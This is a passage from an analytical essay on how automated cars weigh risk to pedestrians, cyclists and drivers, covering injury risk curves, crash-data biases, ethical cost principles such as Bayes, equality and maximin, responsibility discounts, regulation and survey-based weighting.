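Companies that build driverless cars have also published injury models. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study on the website of the robotaxi company Waymo, uses cases from 1999 to 2021 in the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS). It has separate models for frontal collisions with passenger vehicles and with heavy trucks and buses.

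These models estimate the chance of an injury of at least grade 2, 3, 4 and 5. A planner that used all four estimates could treat a collision likely to kill as worse than one likely to break a leg, though its designers would then have to make the judgement that Geisslinger and colleagues avoid. The models use collision speed, the pedestrian's height relative to the bumper, whether the vehicle was accelerating or braking before impact, age and sex.

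Age has a large effect on the risk of death. In Tefft's data, a 70-year-old has about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck 19 km/h faster. A planner that ignores age therefore underestimates the danger to older people and protects them less than their risk of injury justifies.

If a planner used age, a car choosing which of two people to pass more closely would tend to choose the younger one. People would then face more or less danger because of a personal characteristic, which the ethical guidelines are meant to prevent. The planner would also be relying on an age estimated from camera images. In a study that estimates injuries across thousands of past crashes, including age makes the estimate more accurate without affecting how any car drives.

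A designer could avoid the choice by using an older person's injury curve for everyone. The car would then treat people alike and err on the side of caution, but it would drive more slowly or give more room than most encounters need. Accounting for height relative to the bumper raises a milder version of the same question, because the estimated harm would usually differ between children and adults.

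### What police records miss

The accuracy of these curves depends on the crash data used to fit them. Police never hear about many minor collisions, particularly when the pedestrian or cyclist gets up and leaves. Suppose 100 pedestrians are hit at a certain speed and 10 are seriously injured. If police record all 10 serious injuries but only half of the other 90 cases, the records show 10 serious injuries among 55 people, a risk of about 18 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

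Under-reporting therefore makes harm look greater than it is, especially at low speeds, where most people are unhurt or only slightly hurt. It may also help explain why the printed curve starts at 0.011 rather than closer to zero.

Errors in recorded speed can bias the injury risk curve the other way. Police usually arrive after a crash, so they may have only a driver's account or the speed before braking. If a driver braked from 50 to 30 km/h before hitting someone and the record shows 50, the injury looks mild for the speed. Enough such records will make the curve too low at 50 km/h. Random errors in speed also tend to flatten the curve, so that slowing down appears to help less than it does.

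Some databases contain no speeds. SWITRS, California's collection of police crash records, includes speeding violations but not speeds. In a public letter held by the California Transportation Commission (2026), a critic who has written two statistics textbooks objects to a study of the effects of vehicle weight because it used SWITRS and therefore lacked speeds. The critic argues that the violations could have served as a rough substitute and recommends Monfort and Mueller's paper as a model for a better analysis.

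Geisslinger found another distortion in the American data behind his harm model. An impact on the driver's side appeared worse than the same impact on the passenger's side, because cars always have a driver and often no passenger. If he had kept this result, a planner would have had a reason to shift risk towards the passenger side of other cars, even when someone was sitting there. He removed the bias by assigning the same harm to both sides.

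In-depth databases such as GIDAS give better speed estimates, because investigators examine the scene and reconstruct the crash. But GIDAS covers only crashes in which someone was injured, so it too misses people who walked away unhurt. It also reflects German roads and vehicles, so an American operator would have to check that a curve fitted to its data still holds where pickups and large SUVs are common.

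## Combining the risks of different people into one cost

Once the software has estimated a risk for each person near the car, it must combine these risks into one number, the ethical cost. Geisslinger and colleagues use a weighted sum of formulas, each based on an ethical principle, and Li and Okhrin use three of these formulas in their own cost. The principles can rank the same two manoeuvres differently, so the weights partly determine who is put at risk.

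### One choice, three people

Suppose a car is fast approaching a cyclist from behind, with another driver close behind the car. The car can either overtake or brake hard. If it overtakes, there is a 2 percent chance that it hits the cyclist, which would cause a harm of 0.30 to the cyclist and 0.01 to the car's occupant. If it brakes, there is a 10 percent chance that the driver behind runs into it, which would cause a harm of 0.05 to that driver and 0.05 to the occupant.

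| | Overtake | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.006 | 0 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Following driver's risk | 0 | 0.005 |
| Bayes: average risk | 0.0021 | 0.0033 |
| Equality: average difference in risk | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Maximin: greatest harm | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Lower scores are better, so the Bayes principle favours overtaking and the other two favour braking. These invented risks are far too high for ordinary driving, because cars would seriously injure a cyclist about once in every 170 overtakes.

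The example also leaves out the best option, which is to slow down gently. If this carried a 1 percent chance of a rear-end collision, with a harm of 0.03 to each driver, it would be better than both manoeuvres on all three principles, and its only drawback would be the delay. The choice of principle matters most when the car has no such option.

### The Bayes principle

The Bayes principle calls for the lowest average risk:

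J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where R₁ to Rₙ are the risks to the n road users in the scene. The case for it is utilitarian. If the estimates are right, the manoeuvre with the lowest average risk also causes the fewest serious injuries in the long run. If 10,000 cars faced the choice in the example, overtaking would seriously injure about 62 people and braking about 100.

But about 60 of those 62 people would be cyclists, who gain nothing from the overtaking. The main objection to the Bayes principle is that it ignores how risk is distributed, so it can leave one person in great danger to make several others slightly safer. A defender can reply that lowering total risk also lowers most people's own risk over a lifetime of trips. That is true only if people take each role about equally often, and someone who cycles every day and never drives would repeatedly bear extra risk for the benefit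 of others.

Geisslinger and colleagues divide by n to keep the score in the same range however many people are nearby, but this also means that people at no risk lower the score. If ten more people are standing on the pavement, at no risk from either manoeuvre, the Bayes score for overtaking falls from 0.0021 to 0.0005. The ratio between the scores for overtaking and braking stays the same, but the reward for making progress does not shrink to match. Training therefore gives a policy less incentive to give up progress for the cyclist's safety on a busy street than on an empty one.

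### The equality principle

Geisslinger and colleagues add the equality principle to keep the Bayes principle from putting exceptionally high risks on a few people. It takes the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Braking does better on this score because the two drivers share the risk equally. Overtaking puts almost all of it on the cyclist.

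The standard objection to equality, which philosophers call levelling down, is that a situation can become more equal because better-off people lose something, without anyone gaining. De Moura and colleagues give an example, though they use a different formula, which multiplies each person's expected harm by a measure of how unequal the harms are. In their simulated dilemma, a car cannot avoid hitting someone. With the same steering, it can either hold its speed and hit one pedestrian, for a total expected harm of 5.8 on their scale, or accelerate and hit both pedestrians, for a total of 10.8. Under their egalitarian rule, the car accelerates, which spreads the harm more evenly but leaves all four parties, including the two cars, worse off. They suggest that another formula might strike a better compromise.

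When the Bayes and equality terms have equal weights, adding the Bayes term does not always stop a car from endangering people just to make risks equal. This weakens the usual reply that no designer would use equality alone. Suppose a third manoeuvre in the example left both drivers' risks as they are under braking, but also gave the cyclist a 10 percent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.05. Nobody gains from this. The average risk rises from 0.0033 to 0.0050, but the equality score falls from 0.0033 to 0, so their sum falls from 0.0067 to 0.0050. The maximin principle does not penalise the manoeuvre either, because the greatest harm is still 0.05.

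Raising the safest person's risk by a small amount d raises the average risk by d/n and lowers the average difference by 2d/n. A designer can therefore rule out levelling down by giving the Bayes term at least twice the weight of the equality term. Li and Okhrin give them the same weight. With equal weights, the problem arises only when more than three-quarters of the others face a higher risk than the person whose risk is raised. This will be less common in real traffic than in a scene with three people, because most people near a car usually face almost no risk.

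If we add to the example one pedestrian on the pavement who is at no risk from either manoeuvre, the equality score becomes 0.0030 for overtaking and 0.0033 for braking. The equality principle now favours overtaking, although the risks to the cyclist and the drivers have not changed. One remedy is to count only people whose risk depends on which manoeuvre the car chooses.

### The maximin principle

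The maximin principle calls for making the greatest possible harm as small as possible, whatever its probability:

J_M = (greatest harm to anyone)^γ

The exponent γ is at least 1. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so a larger exponent makes the term smaller.

Geisslinger and colleagues trace the maximin principle to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. They include it because a likely bruise and an unlikely death can have the same risk, calculated as probability times severity, and the maximin term gives priority to avoiding the death.

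It does so by disregarding probability, which is also its main weakness. A one-in-a-million chance of a severe collision counts as much as a one-in-ten chance. Harm depends on speed and hardly at all on clearance, so the term favors passing a cyclist more slowly but not leaving more room.

In the example, the maximin principle favors braking only because the probability of hitting the cyclist after braking is treated as zero. A Gaussian forecast never reaches zero, so a car that brakes behind a cyclist still has a tiny chance of hitting them. If the software counted that collision, with its harm of 0.30, the maximin principle would rank braking and overtaking equally. The formula therefore needs a minimum probability below which a collision does not count, but the published equation has none.

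Geisslinger and colleagues respond to the neglect of probability with the exponent, which reduces the influence of the whole term but does not make a likely harm count for more than an unlikely one. De Moura and colleagues' own Rawlsian rule is a better answer because it uses expected harm, which takes probability into account. It starts from the action that spreads expected harm most evenly and switches to another only if that lowers the largest expected harm without leaving anyone else worse off. In the example, it would start from braking and stay there, because overtaking raises the largest risk from 0.005 to 0.006, a much narrower margin than 0.30 against 0.05.

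Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report a broader criticism from a published comment on Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which is that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that in certain scenarios they directly oppose each other. The three-person example is such a scenario. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that no single principle is enough and use weights to settle the conflicts, so the planner's choice in these scenarios depends heavily on the weights.

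### Why equal weights are not neutral

Without the responsibility discount described below, the combined cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

Li and Okhrin set each weight to 3.33, and Geisslinger and colleagues also use equal weights in their example simulation settings. Weighting everything equally appears neutral.

Equal weights would be neutral only if the three terms were of similar size. The Bayes and equality terms use risks, which are harms multiplied by small probabilities, while the maximin term uses harm alone. With every weight and the exponent set to 1, overtaking has a cost of 0.0021 + 0.0040 + 0.30, or about 0.306, and braking has a cost of about 0.057. The maximin term makes up 98 percent of the cost of overtaking. The other two terms together slightly favour overtaking, at 0.0061 against 0.0067 for braking, but this difference is too small to change the outcome.

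A larger exponent reduces this dominance. With an exponent of 3, the maximin term for overtaking is still 0.027, and braking is preferred by a wide margin. The exponent must exceed about 6.2 before the term is small enough for the Bayes principle to change the decision to overtaking. Alternatively, the designer could leave the exponent at 1 and reduce the maximin weight to less than about 1/400 of the other weights.

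No exponent balances the terms in every scene. With an exponent of 6.2, a harm of 0.3 contributes about 0.0006, but a harm of 0.9 contributes 0.52, so the maximin term would again dominate in a high-speed crash. A designer may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

Li and Okhrin do not report the exponent they used. If it was 1, their cost mostly measures the worst harm anyone could suffer, and so largely measures speed. The harm curve's floor of 0.011 would also matter, since it exceeds the Bayes and equality terms combined for either manoeuvre in the example. A designer who wants the weights to reflect how much each term influences the cost could first divide each term by its typical size over a large sample of traffic scenes.

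### Discounts for responsibility

Geisslinger and colleagues also reduce the weight on people who are responsible for the danger they are in. Each road user gets a responsibility value r, from 0 up to but not including 1, which reduces that person's share of the Bayes term:

J_B − J_R = ((1 − r₁)R₁ + (1 − r₂)R₂ + … + (1 − rₙ)Rₙ) / n

This version follows Geisslinger and colleagues' description. The equation in their preprint subtracts the Bayes term from itself, evidently by mistake, which would cancel the term. The printed formula for J_R also lacks the division by n. Without that division, in a scene with three people, the cost would fall as a person's risk rose if that person's r were above one third. Yet they say explicitly that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

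Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility partly by traffic rules. For each road user, the software computes a reachable set, the area that person could physically and legally reach in the time available. Someone who stays inside it bears no responsibility under the rules for a collision there. Someone who could only have got into the collision by breaking a rule does bear responsibility, and the value r would depend on how serious the violation was, although they leave the amounts to future research. They also treat a driver who runs into the vehicle in front as responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small value however well they behave, because the mass and speed of their vehicles create most of the danger in traffic.

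In the example, the following driver has left too little room to stop. If that driver's r exceeds 0.76, the Bayes principle switches from overtaking to braking. The discount here shifts risk from the cyclist, who has done nothing wrong, to the driver.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that such discounts are fair and discourage abuse, since some people may step out in front of an automated car on purpose if they know it will always stop. But the same discount applies to a child who runs after a ball. They discuss a similar case from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who distinguishes a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness from one who is fleeing an attacker. They reply that the software can only act on the limited information it has, and they keep r below 1 so that everyone's safety always carries some weight.

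That reply explains why the software will make mistakes about blame, but it does not show that those mistakes are acceptable. A pedestrian who steps out illegally is already in more danger than almost anyone else on the road, and a discount makes the car accept still more danger to them. It is also doubtful that the discount would deter pedestrians, since few would know the value of r. Li and Okhrin leave responsibility out of their cost.

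### A ceiling on individual risk

The maximum acceptable risk, R_max, sets an absolute limit, whereas the principles so far compare manoeuvres with one another. A path is valid if it stays within R_max and is free of collisions. If any path is valid, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner minimises the sum of the costs for risk, comfort and mobility. If no path is valid, it minimises the risk cost alone.

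In the example, a ceiling of 0.0055 would rule out overtaking, which gives the cyclist a risk of 0.006, and allow braking, which gives each driver a risk of 0.005. Unlike the Bayes principle, a ceiling does not let small benefits to several people justify a large risk to one. At a ceiling of 0.004, neither manoeuvre would be valid, and the choice would depend on the weighted principles.

For the car itself, the planner combines the risks from separate collisions by treating them as independent:

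R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₘ)

where R₁ to Rₘ are the risks to the car from each of the m other road users. Two risks of 0.01 therefore give a combined risk of 0.0199. Geisslinger and colleagues do not do this for other people, citing information asymmetry. A pedestrian with three cars nearby may thus be in more danger than any one car's calculation shows.

A ceiling on each manoeuvre also does not limit a person's total risk over a day. If 100 cars pass a cyclist, each with a 0.0005 chance of seriously injuring them, the cyclist's overall chance of a serious injury is about 5 percent, even though every pass was well below a ceiling of 0.004. The other principles help because they still reduce risks below the ceiling.

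An absolute limit on risk, R_max, depends more on accurate estimates than a comparison between manoeuvres does. If the software underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the Bayes principle still ranks the manoeuvres correctly, but a manoeuvre with ten times the permitted risk can be accepted. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a reliable risk assessment, and they give no value for R_max.

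### Extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists

Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in all three of their cost formulas, but they mention that a designer could multiply the risk and harm of vulnerable road users by an extra factor. In their reward, however, the penalty is 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

Braking in the example reduces the cyclist's risk by 0.006 and adds a total of 0.0098 to the two drivers' risks, or about 1.63 units for each unit it takes from the cyclist. If the designer gives the cyclist a weight above about 1.63, the Bayes principle favours braking. At 1.5, the ratio between the two penalties in Li and Okhrin's reward, it would still favour overtaking.

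Geisslinger and colleagues' small responsibility values for motor vehicles also give the cyclist more relative weight. A value of 0.39 for both drivers has about the same effect as a weight of 1.63 on the cyclist.

One argument for giving pedestrians and cyclists extra weight is that they pose little danger to others but suffer most from the danger that motor vehicles pose. The harm estimate is already higher for people without a vehicle body around them, but it covers only how badly a collision would injure them. The extra weight reflects a judgement about who should bear the risk, so it does not count their vulnerability twice. Two people with the same chance of serious injury may have different claims to protection if one of them created the danger.

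Designers should keep this deliberate priority separate from any factor that corrects a harm curve set too low for pedestrians. Otherwise an outsider who sees a weight of 3 cannot tell whether it gives pedestrians priority or only corrects the curve.

The factor behaves differently in each principle. In the equality term, a weight of 2 on the cyclist makes the score zero when the cyclist has half the risk of everyone else. In the maximin term, the exponent also applies to the weight, so with an exponent of 6.2, doubling a cyclist's harm multiplies the term by more than 70. If the weighted harm exceeds 1, a larger exponent increases the term, although it was meant to reduce it. A designer can avoid both problems by applying the weight after the exponent.

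### Strict priority

A designer who does not want to choose a number can rank people instead. Li and Okhrin describe a 2020 planner by Hong Wang and colleagues that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in descending order of priority. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

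If the ranking in the example puts cyclists first, the car brakes, because braking lowers the cyclist's risk from 0.006 to 0. The ranking is easy to explain, and small benefits to other people can't add up to outweigh the cyclist's risk. It also takes probability into account, which a simple list of whom to avoid does not.

A strict ranking amounts to giving infinite weight to the risk of whoever ranks higher. The car would brake even if overtaking carried a one-in-a-million risk to the cyclist and braking was almost certain to injure the driver behind. Exact ties between estimated risks are also rare, so the people lower down the ranking would hardly ever affect the decision. A designer can make the method more sensible by treating risks as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance. But the tolerance is another number that someone has to choose, and it determines how much danger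 to a driver a small benefit to a cyclist can justify.

### Ethical valence

Evans and colleagues' Ethical Valence Theory pairs each person's claim to safety with a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to give that claim priority. The theory compares individuals' claims instead of adding people's risks together, which means that many small claims cannot outweigh one large one.

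One illustrative ranking puts young pedestrians first, followed by elderly pedestrians, young and elderly vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. The ranking follows surveys of whom people in Western countries would spare, so vulnerable road users do not always rank high, and an adult pedestrian ranks below an elderly passenger.

A rule called a moral profile then weighs the automated car's passengers against everyone else. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless the risk to its own passengers is severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A collision counts as severe if the speed change is large enough to make serious injury fairly likely, typically a 10 percent chance. For a pedestrian, this threshold is 25 km/h.

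Evans and colleagues work through a dilemma in which the car must hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 54 km/h, they class every option as severe. The altruistic car therefore switches to protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At 27 km/h, they class hitting the pedestrian or the wall as less than severe, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

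Under the altruistic profile, the car therefore spares the pedestrian at the lower speed and hits them at the higher speed, where the injury would be worse. This happens because the car switches from protecting one party to protecting the other at a sharp threshold. Evans and colleagues concede that this switch may appear extreme and note that a designer could choose any number of compromises between the two. A weighted sum avoids this sudden reversal but brings back the aggregation they wanted to exclude.

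The valences are more controversial. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age, and Evans and colleagues recognise that this might leave only broad categories such as cyclist and pedestrian. They also discuss an example from Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet reduces the expected injury but gives riders a reason not to wear one, while hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for breaking the rules. The Bayes principle would face the same difficulty if the harm estimate took helmets into account.

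The theory can't be used to choose between overtaking and braking in the three-person example, because it applies only when every available action leads to harm, and both manoeuvres will probably end without a collision. Evans and colleagues leave such choices to the car's ordinary planning, where most of the danger to cyclists arises.

### Risk from each person's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues address ordinary driving, and they ask whose estimate of the risk a planner should use. For each pair made up of the automated car and another road user, they calculate one risk from the car's point of view and one from the other person's. At any given moment, the planner can then minimise one of three costs:

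- egoistic cost = average of the risks to the car from each other road user
- altruistic cost = average of the risks to the other road users from the car
- collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

In the example, the egoistic cost is 0.0001 for overtaking and 0.0025 for braking, so the car overtakes. The altruistic cost is 0.0030 for overtaking and 0.0025 for braking, so the car brakes. The collective cost is 0.0016 for overtaking and 0.0025 for braking, so the car overtakes again. At a single moment, the collective cost adds up the same risks as the Bayes principle and differs only in what it divides them by, so the same objection about fairness applies to it.

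Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest risk along a path. Tolksdorf and colleagues instead add up the risk at every moment, usually giving less weight to later moments, so a pass that lasts longer gets a higher total.

Their method is new in making the other person's risk depend on how well that person can predict the car. A cyclist may not know that a car is approaching in the blind spot, even while the car's sensors are tracking the cyclist closely. The planner models the cyclist's forecast of the car's movement as a spread of possible paths, with the car's planned path as the mean. A wide spread extends the cyclist's part of the risk further from the planned path, which favors leaving more room or waiting. The car can drive more assertively when others can predict it well.

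Tolksdorf and colleagues say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores differences in what people can predict and in how badly a collision would hurt them. The first criticism is fair, but the second is too strong, since Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model accounts for mass and the protection of a vehicle body.

A cyclist's uncertainty about what a car will do can indirectly make contact more likely, even when the car would otherwise pass at a safe distance. A cyclist who does not expect the car may move into its path, and one who is startled may swerve. Being passed without warning is also unpleasant, and a planner could reasonably try to avoid it for that reason alone. But the planner would then be minimising a mixture of injury and alarm, not a chance of serious injury that could be compared with crash records.

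The method also needs a model of what other people expect the car to do, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say such models are at an early stage. They set the spread by hand to low, moderate or high and use the same level for everyone in a scene. A working version would have to give a wider spread to a cyclist who has not looked round than to the driver behind, who can see the car's brake lights. They also assume that the car's movements do not affect the risk between other road users. If the car waited behind a cyclist and this led an impatient driver to overtake them both, the planner would not count the added risk between that driver and the cyclist.

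## Who should set the weights

In practice, the people who write the cost function set its weights. Li and Okhrin chose their own, as did Geisslinger and colleagues, who left room to adjust their planner for a different culture, area of use or individual. These choices hurt nobody in a simulator, but on a public road they help determine how much danger a cyclist faces so that someone else can arrive sooner, and a software team has no special standing to decide that. Public bodies, members of the public responding to surveys, or people who rate how a car behaves could make part of the decision.

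### What the ethics codes settle

Germany's transport minister convened the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which wrote 20 rules. The rules put human life above animals and property. In unavoidable accidents, they ban any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also call for cars that drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but they don't specify any weights.

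The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciles the two by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. Programming a car to minimise the number of victims could likewise be acceptable if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

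The Bayes principle does not guarantee this, because it does not account for how risk is distributed, and a daily cyclist can tell in advance who will bear the extra risk. "In equal measure" is also ambiguous. If automation cuts a driver's risk from 2 to 1 in a million trips and a cyclist's from 10 to 5, both risks halve, but the cyclist's falls five times as much in absolute terms.

Under another rule, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. That protects a pedestrian on the pavement. The rule does not make clear whether it also protects a cyclist in the lane, who takes part in traffic but brings little danger to it. The commission also failed to agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. Its 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president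 of Germany's automobile club, but the published list includes nobody from a cyclists' or pedestrians' association.

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a group of 14 experts advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user be at greater risk of harm from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. Each new model or update would have to meet this standard, even if the industry meets it on average. Cleaner air and less congestion would not make up for extra injuries.

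The experts would also let regulators use automated cars to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists suffered a disproportionate share of the harm, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the danger to them. A car might slow down near cyclists or give them more room, even if this left less room for others. The experts' two main conditions are that the car can reliably detect the people it is meant to protect and that the total harm to other groups does not rise above its current level.

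This tests results but does not produce a weight. Even if cyclists suffer five times as much harm per hour as car occupants, their risk should not necessarily count five times as much. In the earlier overtaking example, every weight above 1.63 has the same effect under the Bayes principle, because the car can only brake or not brake. The size of the disparity also depends on how researchers measure exposure. If cyclists travel at a third of the speed of cars, their disadvantage per kilometre is three times their disadvantage per hour.

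Geisslinger and colleagues describe their planner as the first in line with the group's 20 recommendations, but they still had to choose the weights themselves. Another team could choose very different weights and make the same claim. A regulator who wanted to apply the recommendation would do better to set a target for injuries among cyclists and let manufacturers find weights that meet it.

### Duties of care in law

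Laws on automated vehicles mostly impose a duty of care. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted global rules for driverless cars. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but one of the two main texts, draft UN Regulation 185, will take longer. A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives the countries that belong to the underlying agreement six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must object to stop the regulation. The United States is not a party to that agreement but takes part in a parallel one, for which the forum prepared a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements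 of that technical regulation as a safety management system, several kinds of testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

Comparing a car with a competent driver does not by itself determine how the car should divide risk. Suppose that, over the same distance, competent drivers seriously injure ten people, four of them cyclists, and an automated car seriously injures eight, six of them cyclists. The car would pass a comparison of totals because it is safer overall, but it would fail the expert group's test because it is more dangerous to cyclists. The monitoring reports will therefore be much more useful if they separate injuries by type of road user.

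The European Union comes closest to setting a ranking. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles rules out weighing lives by personal characteristics and forbids placing the lives of people outside the car below those of people inside it. Under the regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take account of how vulnerable other road users are. A planner that put its passengers first would be hard to reconcile with these rules, but one that weighted everyone equally or gave cyclists extra weight could probably comply.

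*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes Germany's 2021 law as the first national framework for cars that drive without a human driver in defined conditions. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law bans favouring one life over another based on personal characteristics but does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments. The law therefore seems to leave more room for adding up risks than the ethics commission did.

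Traffic law does set some numerical rules for drivers' conduct. Germany requires drivers to leave 1.5 m when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 m outside it, and many American states require three feet (about 0.9 m). For the car and cyclist in the earlier table, with a half-metre spread in the forecast, the chance of contact is about 3 percent at three feet and about 0.1 percent at 1.5 m. Unlike a weight, a minimum passing distance also works when the risk estimate is wrong. But it applies only to overtaking, and it does not help a car decide how hard to brake when someone is close behind.

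### What surveys measure

If lawmakers leave the weights open, designers could ask the public. In the best-known attempt, *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan report six online surveys of about 1,900 people in total in the United States. In one, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants would rather ride in a car that protected its passengers no matter what, and they disapproved of regulation forcing cars to minimise deaths.

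The Moral Machine, an online game, gathered about 40 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. It showed players two possible outcomes of an unavoidable crash and asked which the car should choose. Their strongest preferences included sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Evans and colleagues cite the results as evidence that what people expect of cars does not closely match any existing moral theory.

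In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl asked about risk instead of certain death, using interactive pictures of ordinary traffic to find out how people thought an automated car should drive. The answers clearly differed from what simply avoiding collisions would require, and participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit others. The conflict between what people approve of and what they want to ride in may therefore be milder when the choice involves small probabilities of harm.

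None of these answers can be used directly as a weight in a cost function. Someone who would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians might value the passenger's life the same as a pedestrian's, or nine times as highly. To derive a weight, researchers have to find the point at which a respondent changes their mind. If a respondent would let a driver's chance of serious injury rise by up to 3 in 100,000 to cut a cyclist's by 1 in 100,000, that implies weighting the cyclist's injury three times as heavily as the driver's. Few people have an intuitive sense of such numbers, and their answers may change with the wording of the question.

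Asking people to position a car on a picture of a road is more natural, but turning the position into a weight requires a model of the risk. Suppose most people would place the car well away from a cyclist and close to a truck. If the model understates the chance of hitting the cyclist several hundredfold, as an over-confident forecast can, the weight needed to explain their choice will be enormous. Using that weight with a better forecast would make the car far too cautious.

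In most places, far more people also drive than cycle regularly, so a majority of survey respondents might sincerely prefer a weight that suits drivers. The Moral Machine's players chose to take part, so they may not represent the people who share the road with these cars.

Evans and colleagues describe the general dispute over how much public opinion should count. One side argues that automated cars can deliver their benefits only if people accept and use them, so a policy that offends common moral attitudes defeats its own purpose. The other side replies that those attitudes include prejudice and selfishness, which a machine shouldn't copy. For example, a designer who followed the common preference for sparing the young would break the German code. Evans and colleagues want a policy acceptable enough for people to trust and moral enough to leave out the worst human inclinations. That is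 reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which preferences to leave out.

Surveys are better for ruling out weights than for choosing them. If people in every role, including regular cyclists and professional drivers, object to how a car passes a cyclist, its weights or risk estimates are probably wrong.

### Weights learned from ratings

Designers can also train a model to predict people's judgements of the car's behaviour. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a collision and the car had to hold its course, swerve left or swerve right.

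Two raters compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethically appropriate one. Both came from a college population and had no formal training in Kantian or utilitarian ethics. A reward model then learned a score for each action so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The reward used to train the car's decisions was 70 percent learned score and 30 percent basic safety terms.

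Mbrice and colleagues tested the trained system against a utilitarian target, the action that hurts the fewest pedestrians. It matched the target in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). When they removed the human feedback and trained on a reward built into the scenarios, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties and that the system learned this preference faithfully.

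The results do not establish that the system preferred self-sacrifice. The trained system never swerved left, although that was the correct action in exactly half of the 200 scenarios. It therefore got those 100 wrong, and a policy that always swerved left would have got them all right. Mbrice and colleagues report that the system chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios, which may largely be the same half. A preference for self-sacrifice would not obviously explain why the system swerved right but never left.

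The target is also a poor test of self-sacrifice because it counts only pedestrians. A car that endangered its own passengers to spare pedestrians would usually match it. Mbrice and colleagues offer another explanation for the failure in a graph caption, where they attribute it to a reward model that overfitted noise in the raters' preferences. That is quite likely with two raters. The paper does not report how often the raters preferred self-sacrifice, a count that would help settle the question.

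Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They claim nothing about people beyond these two raters, and they kept no statistics on how well the separate group who graded the scenarios agreed with one another. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers in a format that suits a driving simulator and calls for a single decision, so nobody has yet tested the system in simulated traffic. A second version of the experiment, in which the Kantian target was always to hold the course, shows only that the software could learn a constant answer.

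Despite these problems, the method could produce real weights if the raters compared risks. A designer could show them pairs of ordinary manoeuvres and fit a score of the form

score = −(w_C × cyclist's risk + w_D × driver's risk)

The ratio of w_C to w_D is the relative weight on a cyclist's risk that best explains the raters' choices. If the raters were indifferent between a cyclist's risk of 0.001 and a driver's risk of 0.003, the ratio would be 3. The designer could publish this ratio and outsiders could argue about it, but a neural network that scores whole scenes doesn't produce one.

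Learning the weights from ratings moves the decision to whoever picks the raters and the scenes. Raters who watch from the driver's seat may judge a close pass more leniently than raters who watch from the bicycle. Ratings can show what a group prefers, but using them to set the weights requires a reason why that group should decide for everyone else.

### Equal treatment or extra protection

Whoever sets the weights has to decide whether road users who pose little danger to others should get extra protection. The case for equal treatment is that a broken pelvis is as bad for a driver as for a cyclist. The harm estimate should already account for the cyclist's lack of protection, so a further weight means accepting a larger increase in a driver's risk of serious injury for a smaller reduction in a cyclist's.

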